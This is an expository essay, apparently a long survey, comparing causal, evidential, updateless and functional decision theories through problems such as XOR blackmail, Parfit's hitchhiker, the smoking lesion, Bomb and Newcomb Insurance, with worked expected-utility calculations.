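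Suppose the agent cares only about real money and plans to take both boxes if she sees both full. Only her simulated self would ever see that, so SIA makes her sure that she is in the simulation. If she took one box there, the real box would be filled and her real self would get $1,100 instead of $100, so she abandons the plan. If she instead plans to take one box, she is equally likely to be simulated or real. Taking both would gain her $100 if she is real and lose her $900 if she is simulated, so she keeps to the plan. A CDT agent who updates on what she sees can therefore act like an updateless one, since she can no longer infer from seeing a full box that the real box is full.

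Dai's example with payoffs 1, 0 and 2 showed that the three theories are not equivalent, and Demski corrected the post. Dai ranked the theories by how well they coordinate an agent's choices. CDT with SIA can't reliably coordinate even choices that follow the same observation. EDT with SSA coordinates those, but not choices that follow different observations. UDT1 can probably coordinate some of the latter. Demski later added a note that he no longer endorsed the post's direction, though he still endorsed most of its specific observations. He had himself identified one problem, which is that a logical inductor can't be uncertain about what it has observed. An agent who works out a digit of π knows it, and can't consider that she might be in a simulation where Omega has tampered with the calculation.

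Not every predictor runs a copy of the agent. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate whether a CDT agent can still hold beliefs about her location that support the best policy. Sometimes she only needs to imagine that the predictor might simulate her. For example, a predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves like one who tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Under SIA, she has a 1/3 probability of being the simulation, so taking one box is better by about $332,667 in expectation.

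In a harder example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice without remembering the first time, and she counts as defecting if she defects either time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. She would do the same if, for each choice, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore assign probability 6/7 to being one of Theodora's six simulations. Three of Dorothea's policies pass the test. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is her best policy, worth 2.19. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is her worst policy, worth 1.68.

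Cooper and colleagues generalise this to any problem in which the behaviour of the predictors and twins varies smoothly (differentiably) with the agent's policy. With suitable beliefs about who she might be, every best policy passes. If the dependence is continuous but not smooth, they can only approach the best policy through a series of approximations. If it has jumps, as when a predictor rewards only agents who are certain to take one box, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs make the best policy pass. Beliefs are reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise. They also require each copy to randomise independently.

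A causal theorist could use these results to endorse one-boxing without giving up causation. But she would have to believe that she might exist only in the predictor's mind, even when the predictor runs no simulation. The results also define the best policy evidentially, as the one with the highest expected utility conditional on adopting it, including whatever adopting it indicates about other people's choices. CDT with modified beliefs permits that policy, but it also permits others that are worse by the same standard.

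### The fault in UDT1

UDT1 doesn't use any of these beliefs, but in 2010 Dai found that it had a coordination problem of its own. In his example, Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and nothing otherwise.

On the input "1", UDT1 evaluates each output by what would follow if S returned it. If S returns A, it might also return A on the input "2". By symmetry, returning B on "1" would then mean returning B on "2", so both outputs look worthless. Alternatively, S might return B on "2" if it returns A on "1". By symmetry, returning B on "1" would then mean returning A on "2", so both outputs look worth $10. The two outputs tie in either case, so S might as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

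The remedy, UDT1.1, is to choose a whole policy before looking at the input. In McAllister's notation, the algorithm calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, where M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E on the supposition that S implements f. It finds the best mapping f* and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). Here there are four mappings, and the two that give the copies different outputs are tied for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. They might both select "A on 1, B on 2", and then each copy carries out its own part.

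UDT1 would also succeed with a cleverly chosen M. M could predict that on input "1" output A leads to $10 and B to nothing, and that on input "2" it is the other way round. S would then return A on "1" and B on "2", and M's predictions for those outputs would come true. But M would need to contain the coordinated solution before S had chosen anything. Dai's treatment of the driver relied on a similar assumption. A UDT1 agent who considers one random string at a time can't tell whether that string belongs to the third on which she should exit, so his solution is really a policy.

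Dai had assumed that logical correlations between an agent's outputs would be enough to produce the best overall policy, and this case shows they aren't. On the evidential reading, UDT1.1 still conditions, but on S implementing the whole input-output mapping f instead of on S returning Y on input X. Since f specifies all of the agent's outputs, UDT1.1 no longer has to guess how one bears on another. It does still have to work out how f bears on what other agents do, and Dai thought that agents with different code or preferences might not be able to coordinate by logical correlation alone.

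### An agent without a "now"

Some theorists would rather exclude the driver's problem than solve it. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one can and should describe decision problems so that no two points on the same path look alike to the agent, and that the paradox then disappears. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls this the "Heraclitus property", since it means that no one faces the same information twice. Game theorists usually make the stronger assumption of perfect recall, which according to *Conditional Recall* (2025) amounts to remembering what one did, remembering what one knew, and having an unambiguous past, present and future. Knowing how many actions have occurred is enough to rule out absent-mindedness, because players can then always tell apart two points on the same path. *Efficient representations for team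 and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players know this.

These restrictions build a "now" into the description of the problem, but UDT1.1 doesn't need one. If the driver has a clock, its reading is part of her input, and the best policy is to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, which is worth 4. Without a clock, the same calculation gives a best policy worth 4/3.

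A driver who decides without a "now" has a plan she never has reason to revise, and she doesn't need to choose between SIA and SSA. If someone asks her to bet on where she is, she can include the bet in her policy. The dispute over her "real" probability then becomes a question about which bets will be settled. Suppose she continues with probability 2/3 and can bet at every junction, winning $1 if it is the first and losing some amount if it is the second. If every bet counts, she breaks even over many trips when that amount is $1.50, which matches SIA's probability of 3/5 for being at the first junction. If only one bet per trip counts, selected at random from those she made, she breaks even at $2, which matches SSA's 2/3.

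UDT does not give the driver a probability that she has already passed her exit. She may wonder about this at a junction even when nothing is at stake, and the question seems to have an answer. Dai said that UDT works in this problem but isn't very satisfying as an account of what to believe. By using UDT, the driver also loses the easy method of improving her choices one at a time, since a policy that no single change would improve may still be a bad one. As with UDT1, she can't have indexical preferences.

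## Blackmail and the hitchhiker: choosing a policy by conditioning

On the evidential reading, a UDT1.1 agent conditions on policies using her prior, whereas an EDT agent conditions on acts after updating. The difference matters in the blackmail problem, where an EDT agent pays and gets nothing for it. It also matters in the hitchhiker problem, where she refuses to pay, though being willing to pay would have saved her life.

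### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the first problem, XOR blackmail, to Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts how she would respond to a certain letter, and then decides whether to send it. According to the letter, the predictor sends it if and only if either the house has termites or she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, but not both. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) Suppose for simplicity that the predictor never errs, and that the letter arrives.

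EDT conditions on the letter and then on each act. If she pays, she has no termites, so paying is worth −$1,000. If she refuses, she has them, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000. EDT recommends paying.

Now compare the two policies from the prior point of view.

| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | letter comes, she loses $1,000 | no letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
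| Refuse | no letter, she loses nothing | letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

If t is her prior probability of termites, the policies are worth

pay: −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

refuse: −1,000,000t

Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t), which is $990 if t is 1%. Payers have termites just as often as refusers do. The only difference is that a payer gets the letter exactly when her house is sound, and she pays $1,000 each time.

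An updateless evidentialist refuses to pay, and she needs no causal graph to decide this. She conditions on a policy but not on the letter. Her prior contains no correlation between her policy and termites, so the probability of termites is t under both policies.

The result also holds if the predictor is fallible. Suppose the predictor misjudges her 1% of the time and t is again 1%. After she reads the letter, her probability of having termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so EDT still recommends paying. Refusing is still the better policy, because someone who refuses loses no money to the blackmailer and is no more likely to have termites than someone who pays.

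The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the agent pays even if she knows her own motives perfectly. The correlation comes from the letter. Termites and a disposition to pay are independent, but both affect whether the letter arrives, and learning of a common effect makes its causes correlated, just as fires and burglaries become correlated once an alarm sounds. An EDT agent who foresaw this would pay up to $990 to have a neighbour burn her post unread.

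CDT also refuses, because paying would not cause the house to be free of termites. But suppose a CDT agent gets the letter, refuses, and finds termites. She would say that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still have been there, which oddly implies that the predictor who never errs would have erred. An FDT agent would say that if she had paid, the letter would not have come.

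### Paying for a rescue that has already happened

The second problem is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

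Once in the city, an agent who follows CDT or EDT keeps her money. She has already been rescued, and paying is neither a cause of the rescue nor, now that she knows about it, evidence for it. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. From the prior point of view, the policies are worth

pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

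refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An updateless evidentialist pays. She would do so even if the driver were right only 50.1% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that this is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in another setting. The rescue corresponds to the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Yet some philosophers who would take both boxes would pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these philosophers may be swayed by vivid details or by the thought of betraying someone who saved their life. They conclude that such intuitions aren't much of a guide.

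EDT goes wrong in opposite ways in the two problems. Updating on the letter creates a correlation between paying and having no termites, while updating on arrival in the city removes the correlation between paying and being rescued. An agent who doesn't update avoids both effects.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for selecting policies. An agent who selects policies can always behave as if she had updated, by picking the policy that updating would lead to, but the reverse is not always possible. Policy selection therefore does at least as well as updating when judged by the prior, but someone who thinks an agent should act on her current beliefs will not accept that standard.

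Ordinary blackmail gives similar results. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each. Only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. EDT and CDT agents both pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so they attract blackmail. If e is the probability that she wrongly predicts a refuser will pay, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Refusing is therefore better if e is below 0.1%. If e is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, and an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, but the agent pays if e is 0.11%, since refusing would then cost $1,100.

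### Cutting links and forgetting facts

The four rules from *Operationalizing FDT* differ in whether the agent cuts the links into her choice and whether she forgets what she has observed downstream of it. In a graph of physical causes, forgetting makes no difference, because the effects of an act lie in the future and she can't have observed them yet. In a graph of computations, she can already have observed something downstream of her choice, as the hitchhiker in the city has observed her own arrival, which depends on what her algorithm does there.

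*Operationalizing FDT* reports the verdicts on the hitchhiker and the verdicts of the two forgetting rules on a logical version of XOR blackmail. The remaining entries follow from the same definitions.

| | Hitchhiker | Termite letter | Logical XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: cut incoming links, remember | doesn't pay | pays | refuses |
| Option 2: cut incoming links, forget | pays | refuses | refuses |
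| Option 3: keep incoming links, remember (EDT) | doesn't pay | pays | pays |
| Option 4: keep incoming links, forget | pays | refuses | pays |

In the first two columns, only forgetting matters. Cutting the incoming links doesn't help with the termite letter, because the misleading correlation arises downstream, from her knowledge that the letter came.

In the logical version, the agent receives no letter. Instead, early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, she finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will set fire to $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not a logical cause of survival, so the correlation must come from facts upstream of both. She has no downstream observation to forget, so under option 4 she still treats burning the money as proof that she will live, and she burns it. Option 2 removes the correlation between burning the money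 and surviving, so under that option she keeps the $10.

So refusing to update on observations does not fully solve the evidentialist's problem if she still updates on proofs. She could also refuse to update on the proof. A policy of burning the money has the same fault as paying in response to the termite letter when she judges it from a state in which she had not yet found the proof. But this requires a prior that is uncertain about a theorem she now knows, and nobody has worked out in general how much mathematics such a prior should leave uncertain.

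*Operationalizing FDT* also considers rejecting the example. In the original problem, the agent learns of the correlation from a predictor she trusts. An agent who never updates on observations cannot learn it that way, and it is hard to see how she could prove it unless burning the money were upstream of her death. A committed evidentialist might instead burn the $10 and see nothing wrong with doing so. The post leaves open which answer is right, and therefore whether to choose option 2 or option 4.

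### Six theories and their verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues reach a related classification using mechanised causal graphs, in which each ordinary variable has a parent representing the mechanism that sets its value. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule R, which amounts to her policy when she has only one decision to make. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction, so the prediction depends on the rule and not on the act.

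A theory is updateful if it selects D and conditions on the observations O, and updateless if it selects R without conditioning on O. Within each group, a theory may condition on the choice, intervene on it in a graph of physical causes, or intervene on it in a graph that includes logical causes.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
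| EDT | E[U given D, O] | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), O], physical | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(D), O], logical | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given R] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(R)], physical | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(R)], logical | one box | one box | cooperate |

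An agent needs both changes to take only one box when the boxes are transparent. If it selects R but still conditions on seeing the million, it will take both boxes.

Updatelessness has no effect in the last column, because the twins observe nothing that bears on their choice. The result depends on how the theory connects the two players' rules, which come from identical source code. In a physical graph, the code is a common cause of both rules, so intervening on one doesn't change the other, and updateless CDT defects. In the logical graph, the twin's rule is downstream of the agent's, so intervening on the agent's rule also affects the twin's. Updateless EDT doesn't depend on which graph is used, because conditioning on one rule changes the probability of the other in both.

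Updateful FDT seems to pay when it receives the termite letter, as EDT does, although MacDermott and colleagues expect it to refuse. In their formula, the agent intervenes on her decision in the logical graph and then conditions on having received the letter, so paying still implies that she has no termites. FDT refuses because it is updateless, and updateless EDT refuses for the same reason.

They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers consider questionably well defined. Updateless EDT also has the practical advantage of needing only correlations between rules and outcomes. FDT needs the effects of logical interventions. Experiments that assign decision rules to agents at random can in principle produce a graph of physical causes, but nobody knows how to discover the effects of a logical intervention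 even in principle. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity. Correlations between rules and outcomes are still harder to collect than correlations between acts and outcomes, because a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert, for example, never shows whether she would have paid.

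MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. They are judging UDT by the verdicts Dai wanted. His 2009 algorithm doesn't settle how to classify it, because the algorithm leaves open how the agent works out the consequences of an output.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines a defence of standard decision theory that Meacham calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't irrevocably commit themselves to a plan. The principle would excuse EDT in both of the problems above, since an EDT agent who could bind herself early enough would refuse to pay for the letter and would pay the driver. Meacham argues against the principle, and without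 it both results still count against EDT.

Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, is a rule for agents who can't bind themselves. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that selects an act for every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, which reflect her observations, her utilities and the available acts. A cohesive agent follows the comprehensive strategy with the highest expected utility from her initial point of view. The theory has an evidential version, which cooperates with a twin, and a causal version, which defects. They belong in the table's rows for updateless EDT and updateless CDT, respectively. Neither version refers to the output of an algorithm, so cohesive decision theory is updateless like UDT but doesn't treat the agent as a computation.

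Theories that select policies have to deal with policies that would make an accurate predictor impossible. With transparent boxes, an agent might plan to take one box if and only if she sees that the million is missing. That plan makes any forecast of her act false. MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham stipulates that agents can't follow such plans. They instead avoid the problem by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

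### When a cause affects the policy

Updateless EDT can still inherit a correlation that its choice does not produce. Whether it does depends on how the correlation arises.

In this version of the smoking lesion, smoking is again worth +1 and cancer −10, half the population has the gene, and everyone with the gene gets cancer, while no one else does. If the gene affects behaviour only by causing a craving, the craving is an observation, and a policy specifies what to do with or without one. The gene affects which part of the policy the agent carries out but not which policy she has. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 under every policy, so always smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and never smoking is worth −5. She smokes, and unlike someone who uses the tickle defence, she does so without conditioning on the craving.

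Now suppose that the gene affects which policy people adopt, and that 80% of those with a policy of smoking have it, compared with 20% of those with a policy of abstaining. Conditioning on a policy gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, as conditioning on the act did in the original problem. The agent has no observation to set aside, so being updateless doesn't help her.

But if agents who choose their policies by this rule share a prior and a utility function, they all arrive at the same policy, and a policy that never varies can't be correlated with a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection to the original problem and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They argue that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so an EDT agent who believes that smokers like her tend to have the lesion has false beliefs about EDT agents.

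The correlation survives only if the agents differ in a way that affects their choices and is hidden from them. In one example, a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind gains 10 from smoking and the other loses 1. A hunter who has the serial numbers destroys every robot of the first kind, whether or not it smokes, and each destroyed robot loses 100. Each robot calculates with its own utility function, but its beliefs contain no information about which function that is.

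Under EDT, a smoke-lover that smokes gets evidence that the hunter is coming for it. If all smoke-lovers smoked, this evidence would be overwhelming, and each would rather abstain. If they smoked only as often as the other kind does by accident, smoking would be no evidence, and each would want to smoke. They settle at the rate where smoking raises the probability of destruction by 0.1, because 0.1 × 100 cancels the gain of 10. If the other kind smokes by accident 1% of the time, the smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. The hunter destroys them all anyway, so they gain nothing by giving up nearly all the pleasure of smoking, whereas CDT smoke-lovers smoke. An updateless version of EDT does no better than the ordinary one, since the robots have made no observation that misleads them.

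This looks like an advantage for causal reasoning, but different payoffs can make CDT look worse. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not, and that it no longer cares about being destroyed. Suppose also that the other kind of robot never has a reason to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it equally likely to be either kind values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover correctly reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so if it smokes, it must be one, and smoking is worth 10. Some readers defended CDT's caution even here. The problem may lie more in the robots' ignorance of their own values than in either decision rule.

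MacDermott and colleagues therefore seem right that updateless EDT can replace FDT for an agent who knows her own prior and utility function. The substitution is riskier for people, who often don't know what makes them choose as they do.

FDT avoids the robots' mistake by distinguishing predictions of the agent's algorithm from mere correlations. William MacAskill objects to this distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a predictor relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She runs nothing like the agent's algorithm, so FDT presumably recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill then imagines a simple physical process, like the lesion, gradually becoming more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

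He also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one omits it. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means the opposite in that country, but different algorithms if it has its usual meaning.

Updateless EDT escapes both objections. The value of one-boxing changes smoothly with the strength of the correlation, and either calculator is perfectly good evidence about the other whatever the signs mean. But treating all correlations alike can lead to worse choices. Suppose half of the agents are Scots, the predictor fills the opaque box only for Scots, and 90% of Scots but only 10% of the English have a policy of taking one box. An updateless evidentialist whose prior includes these figures values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. She takes one box even if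 she knows that she is English and the box is empty. Ordinary EDT would condition on her nationality and take both boxes. Declining to update therefore makes EDT worse in cases like this, where nationality affects the policy itself.

### Knowingly taking a loss

MacAskill's best-known objection applies to any updateless theory, whether or not it uses causal notions. In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

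CDT and EDT take Right, while FDT and updateless EDT take Left. If dying this way is as bad as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left costs D / 10²⁴ dollars on average, because the bomb is there only if the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is better unless D is more than 10²⁶.

MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for a principle that any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should take the act that brings her the most.

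One reply is that a note changes the problem. If the predictor simulated the agent without a note, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. This policy is safe and usually costs nothing. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* blocks this reply by making both boxes transparent and having the predictor forecast what the agent does on seeing exactly this bomb. Taking Left then kills the agent in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs, and the policy still conflicts with Guaranteed Payoffs.

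Defenders also compare the bomb to ransomware. A gang that predicts its victims well attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing will very occasionally be attacked by mistake and lose its data, but the policy may still be the best one available. On this view, the agent in front of the bomb is in the rare losing branch of a good policy. Critics answer that she knows which branch she is in. They have also varied the case so that the loss is not rare. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only the people she expects to painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. An updateless agent who values being awake highly enough will cut off her leg when the time comes, although doing so can't affect whether she was woken.

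Guaranteed Payoffs also has an awkward consequence for the hitchhiker. Once she is in the city, she knows exactly what each act will bring her, so the principle requires her to keep the $1,000. Anyone who thinks she should pay must give up the principle or say that she cares about honesty or gratitude as well as money. Those who choose the second option can still reject Left, since honesty doesn't require anyone to burn to death.

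Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but this person is already being blackmailed. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. One reader replied that the victim might be a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's mind, and that her refusal would be a sign of this. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

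Schwarz uses his example Procreation to argue against the claim that FDT agents do better. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them, and the FDT agents in this family end up miserable. Updateless EDT gives the same recommendation if his policy is correlated with his father's, because it doesn't condition on the fact that he exists. One commenter objected that if everyone in the line reasoned this way with certainty, each father's choice would depend on his own father's without end. Schwarz replied that he had meant the link to be only probable.

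Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. An FDT agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, smokes, pays the driver and refuses both blackmailers. They add a version of Death in Damascus in which Death is infallible but the agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give her an even chance of escaping. A CDT agent who values her life at $1,000,000 declines the coin, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so thinks her chances are at least even without it. They concede that someone could reward or punish agents simply for using a particular theory. But they call a problem "fair" if its outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

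Schwarz doubts that this comparison is neutral. Among agents already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they face it. The definition of fairness raises the same doubt. If "depend" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better, and if it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends on a box the agent can't affect. An updateless evidentialist can likewise show that her policy has the highest expected utility according to her prior, but a critic can reply that she no longer believes that prior.

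Schwarz would get some of the same benefits by changing what agents want. A proud CDT agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than give in refuses to pay, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. A CDT agent who cares about her twin as much as herself cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. These changes in preferences wouldn't lead anyone to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz doesn't mind, since he thinks such problems almost never arise. They would also have to be extreme to repair ordinary EDT, since an EDT agent would refuse to pay when she gets the termite letter only if she valued her pride at more than $999,000.

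## Decisions in sequence: where an order of events is still needed

The agents in the blackmail and hitchhiker problems each make one decision. An agent who makes many decisions also learns between them, and her later choices may be evidence about her current situation. A theory for such an agent has to specify how much of her future behaviour she conditions on and, if the theory is updateless, how much she may know when she picks her policy.

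### The next act or the whole policy

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) study an agent who alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. She wants to maximize the total utility of her observations. A hidden state of the world can influence both her acts and her observations. As in Jeffrey's theory, she assigns a probability to each of her own acts. None of these probabilities may be zero, so she can condition on any act.

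She values an act a by averaging over the possible next observations e:

Σ P(e) · (u(e) + the value of continuing after e)

If h is everything she has done and observed so far, there are three candidates for P(e):

action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, and her later acts follow her policy)

causal: P(e | h, do(a))

EDT has two versions because an agent's future acts can be evidence too, but CDT has only one. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the agent's next act and all her later ones gives the same probabilities as intervening on the next act alone. The later interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state, and they can't affect an earlier observation because every arrow in the graph runs forward in time.

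CDT's advice also depends on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. Two models can agree on the probability of every sequence of acts and observations, even if one attributes the uncertainty to a hidden state and the other to chance in how the world responds. Both versions of EDT give the same advice in either model, but CDT's advice may differ, because it matches the action-evidential version's when only one hidden state is possible. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing between such models.

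The first example is a sequential version of the smoking lesion. A parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, and infection would cost her 10 unless she pays a doctor 4 to remove the parasite. If she doesn't see the doctor, she may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Infected people meet a kitten 20% of the time, and pet it 80% of the time when they do. Healthy people always meet one and pet it 20% of the time. Under both versions of EDT, she would not pet a kitten, because petting is evidence of infection.

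An action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so she accepts the loss of 4 and sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent also takes into account that she would not pet the kitten. This lowers her probability of infection to about 35% and raises the value of skipping the doctor to −3.5, so she stays at home. A CDT agent sees the doctor and then pets the kitten.

The −3.5 depends on an odd feature of the model. Even if no kitten appears, the agent has to perform an idle second act, which she treats as a coin toss. Conditioning on any policy halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, and in all of them she is infected. Without the idle act, her probability of infection would be about 51%, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1, and she would go. The problem arises because Everitt and colleagues represent a policy by the set of histories compatible with it,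 and a history in which she is infected and never meets a kitten is compatible with any policy about kittens.

On the evidential reading, UDT conditions on what the agent's algorithm would return if she met a kitten, which is a fact about her even if she never meets one. If 20% of infected people and 80% of healthy people would refrain from petting, learning that she would refrain lowers her probability of infection to 20%, and skipping the doctor is then worth −2. So the contrast that Everitt and colleagues wanted to illustrate is real, and larger than in their own calculation.

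Their definition also raises the question of whether she could prevent rain by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Suppose rain is 50% likely and she would perform the improbable act on only 1% of rainy days. The histories compatible with her plan include all the dry days but only 1% of the rainy ones, so conditional on the plan, the probability of rain is about 1%. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans are not time consistent, meaning she would no longer want to follow them when the time came. If she conditioned on her algorithm's output instead, the probability of rain would stay at 50%, as long as her algorithm and the weather are independent.

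The time-consistency requirement matters in their second example, a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent initially thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
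| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

A policy-evidential agent would be just as happy to look and then take one box as to take one box without looking. But she can't follow the plan that involves looking, because once she sees the contents she will want both boxes. She therefore refuses to look, and would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed, while an action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000. UDT1.1 could look and still take one box. Conditioning on a whole policy is not enough to make a theory updateless, because the policy-evidential agent still updates on each observation before she acts.

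In a third example, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for taking both boxes. Both evidential agents decline, because they will take one box anyway. If the offer comes before the prediction, a CDT agent expects $501,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it, so she signs. After the prediction, the contract is worthless to her.

### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed uses a sequence of choices to attack the usual argument for taking both boxes. The argument relies on the principle that nobody should choose an act if she knows that a particular alternative would leave her better off. He thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates the second principle. Schwarz discusses Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

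The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, she must bet on whether the predictor was right about her. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her totals are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
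|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

She is almost certain that the predictor is right, so she will bet "right" at the second stage. Knowing this, if she is confident that the predictor expected her to take one box, she may do so at the first stage, since she then gets $125 instead of $25. If she is confident that the predictor expected her to take both, she should take both. So CDT leads her to either the first row or the third. But the fourth row is $50 better than the first whatever the predictor expected, and the second row is $50 better than the third.

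Schwarz answers that an agent controls only her present choice, so when she chooses boxes, she should treat her later bet like another person's act. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone, so a causal theorist doesn't criticise either of them. Similarly, the agent who takes one box can't also make herself bet "wrong" later.

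He admits it is still puzzling that it matters whether the agent makes two choices or one, since she learns nothing relevant between the two stages and her desires stay the same. If she could choose an act and a bet together, under CDT she could not settle on either of the combinations that she reaches by choosing them in turn. Suppose she can also make her first choice by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee. If she makes a single decision, CDT allows her to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75. If she chooses in turn, Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends one box and then a bet on "right", from which she expects $125, so by her own estimate she is better off when she can't choose the whole plan at once.

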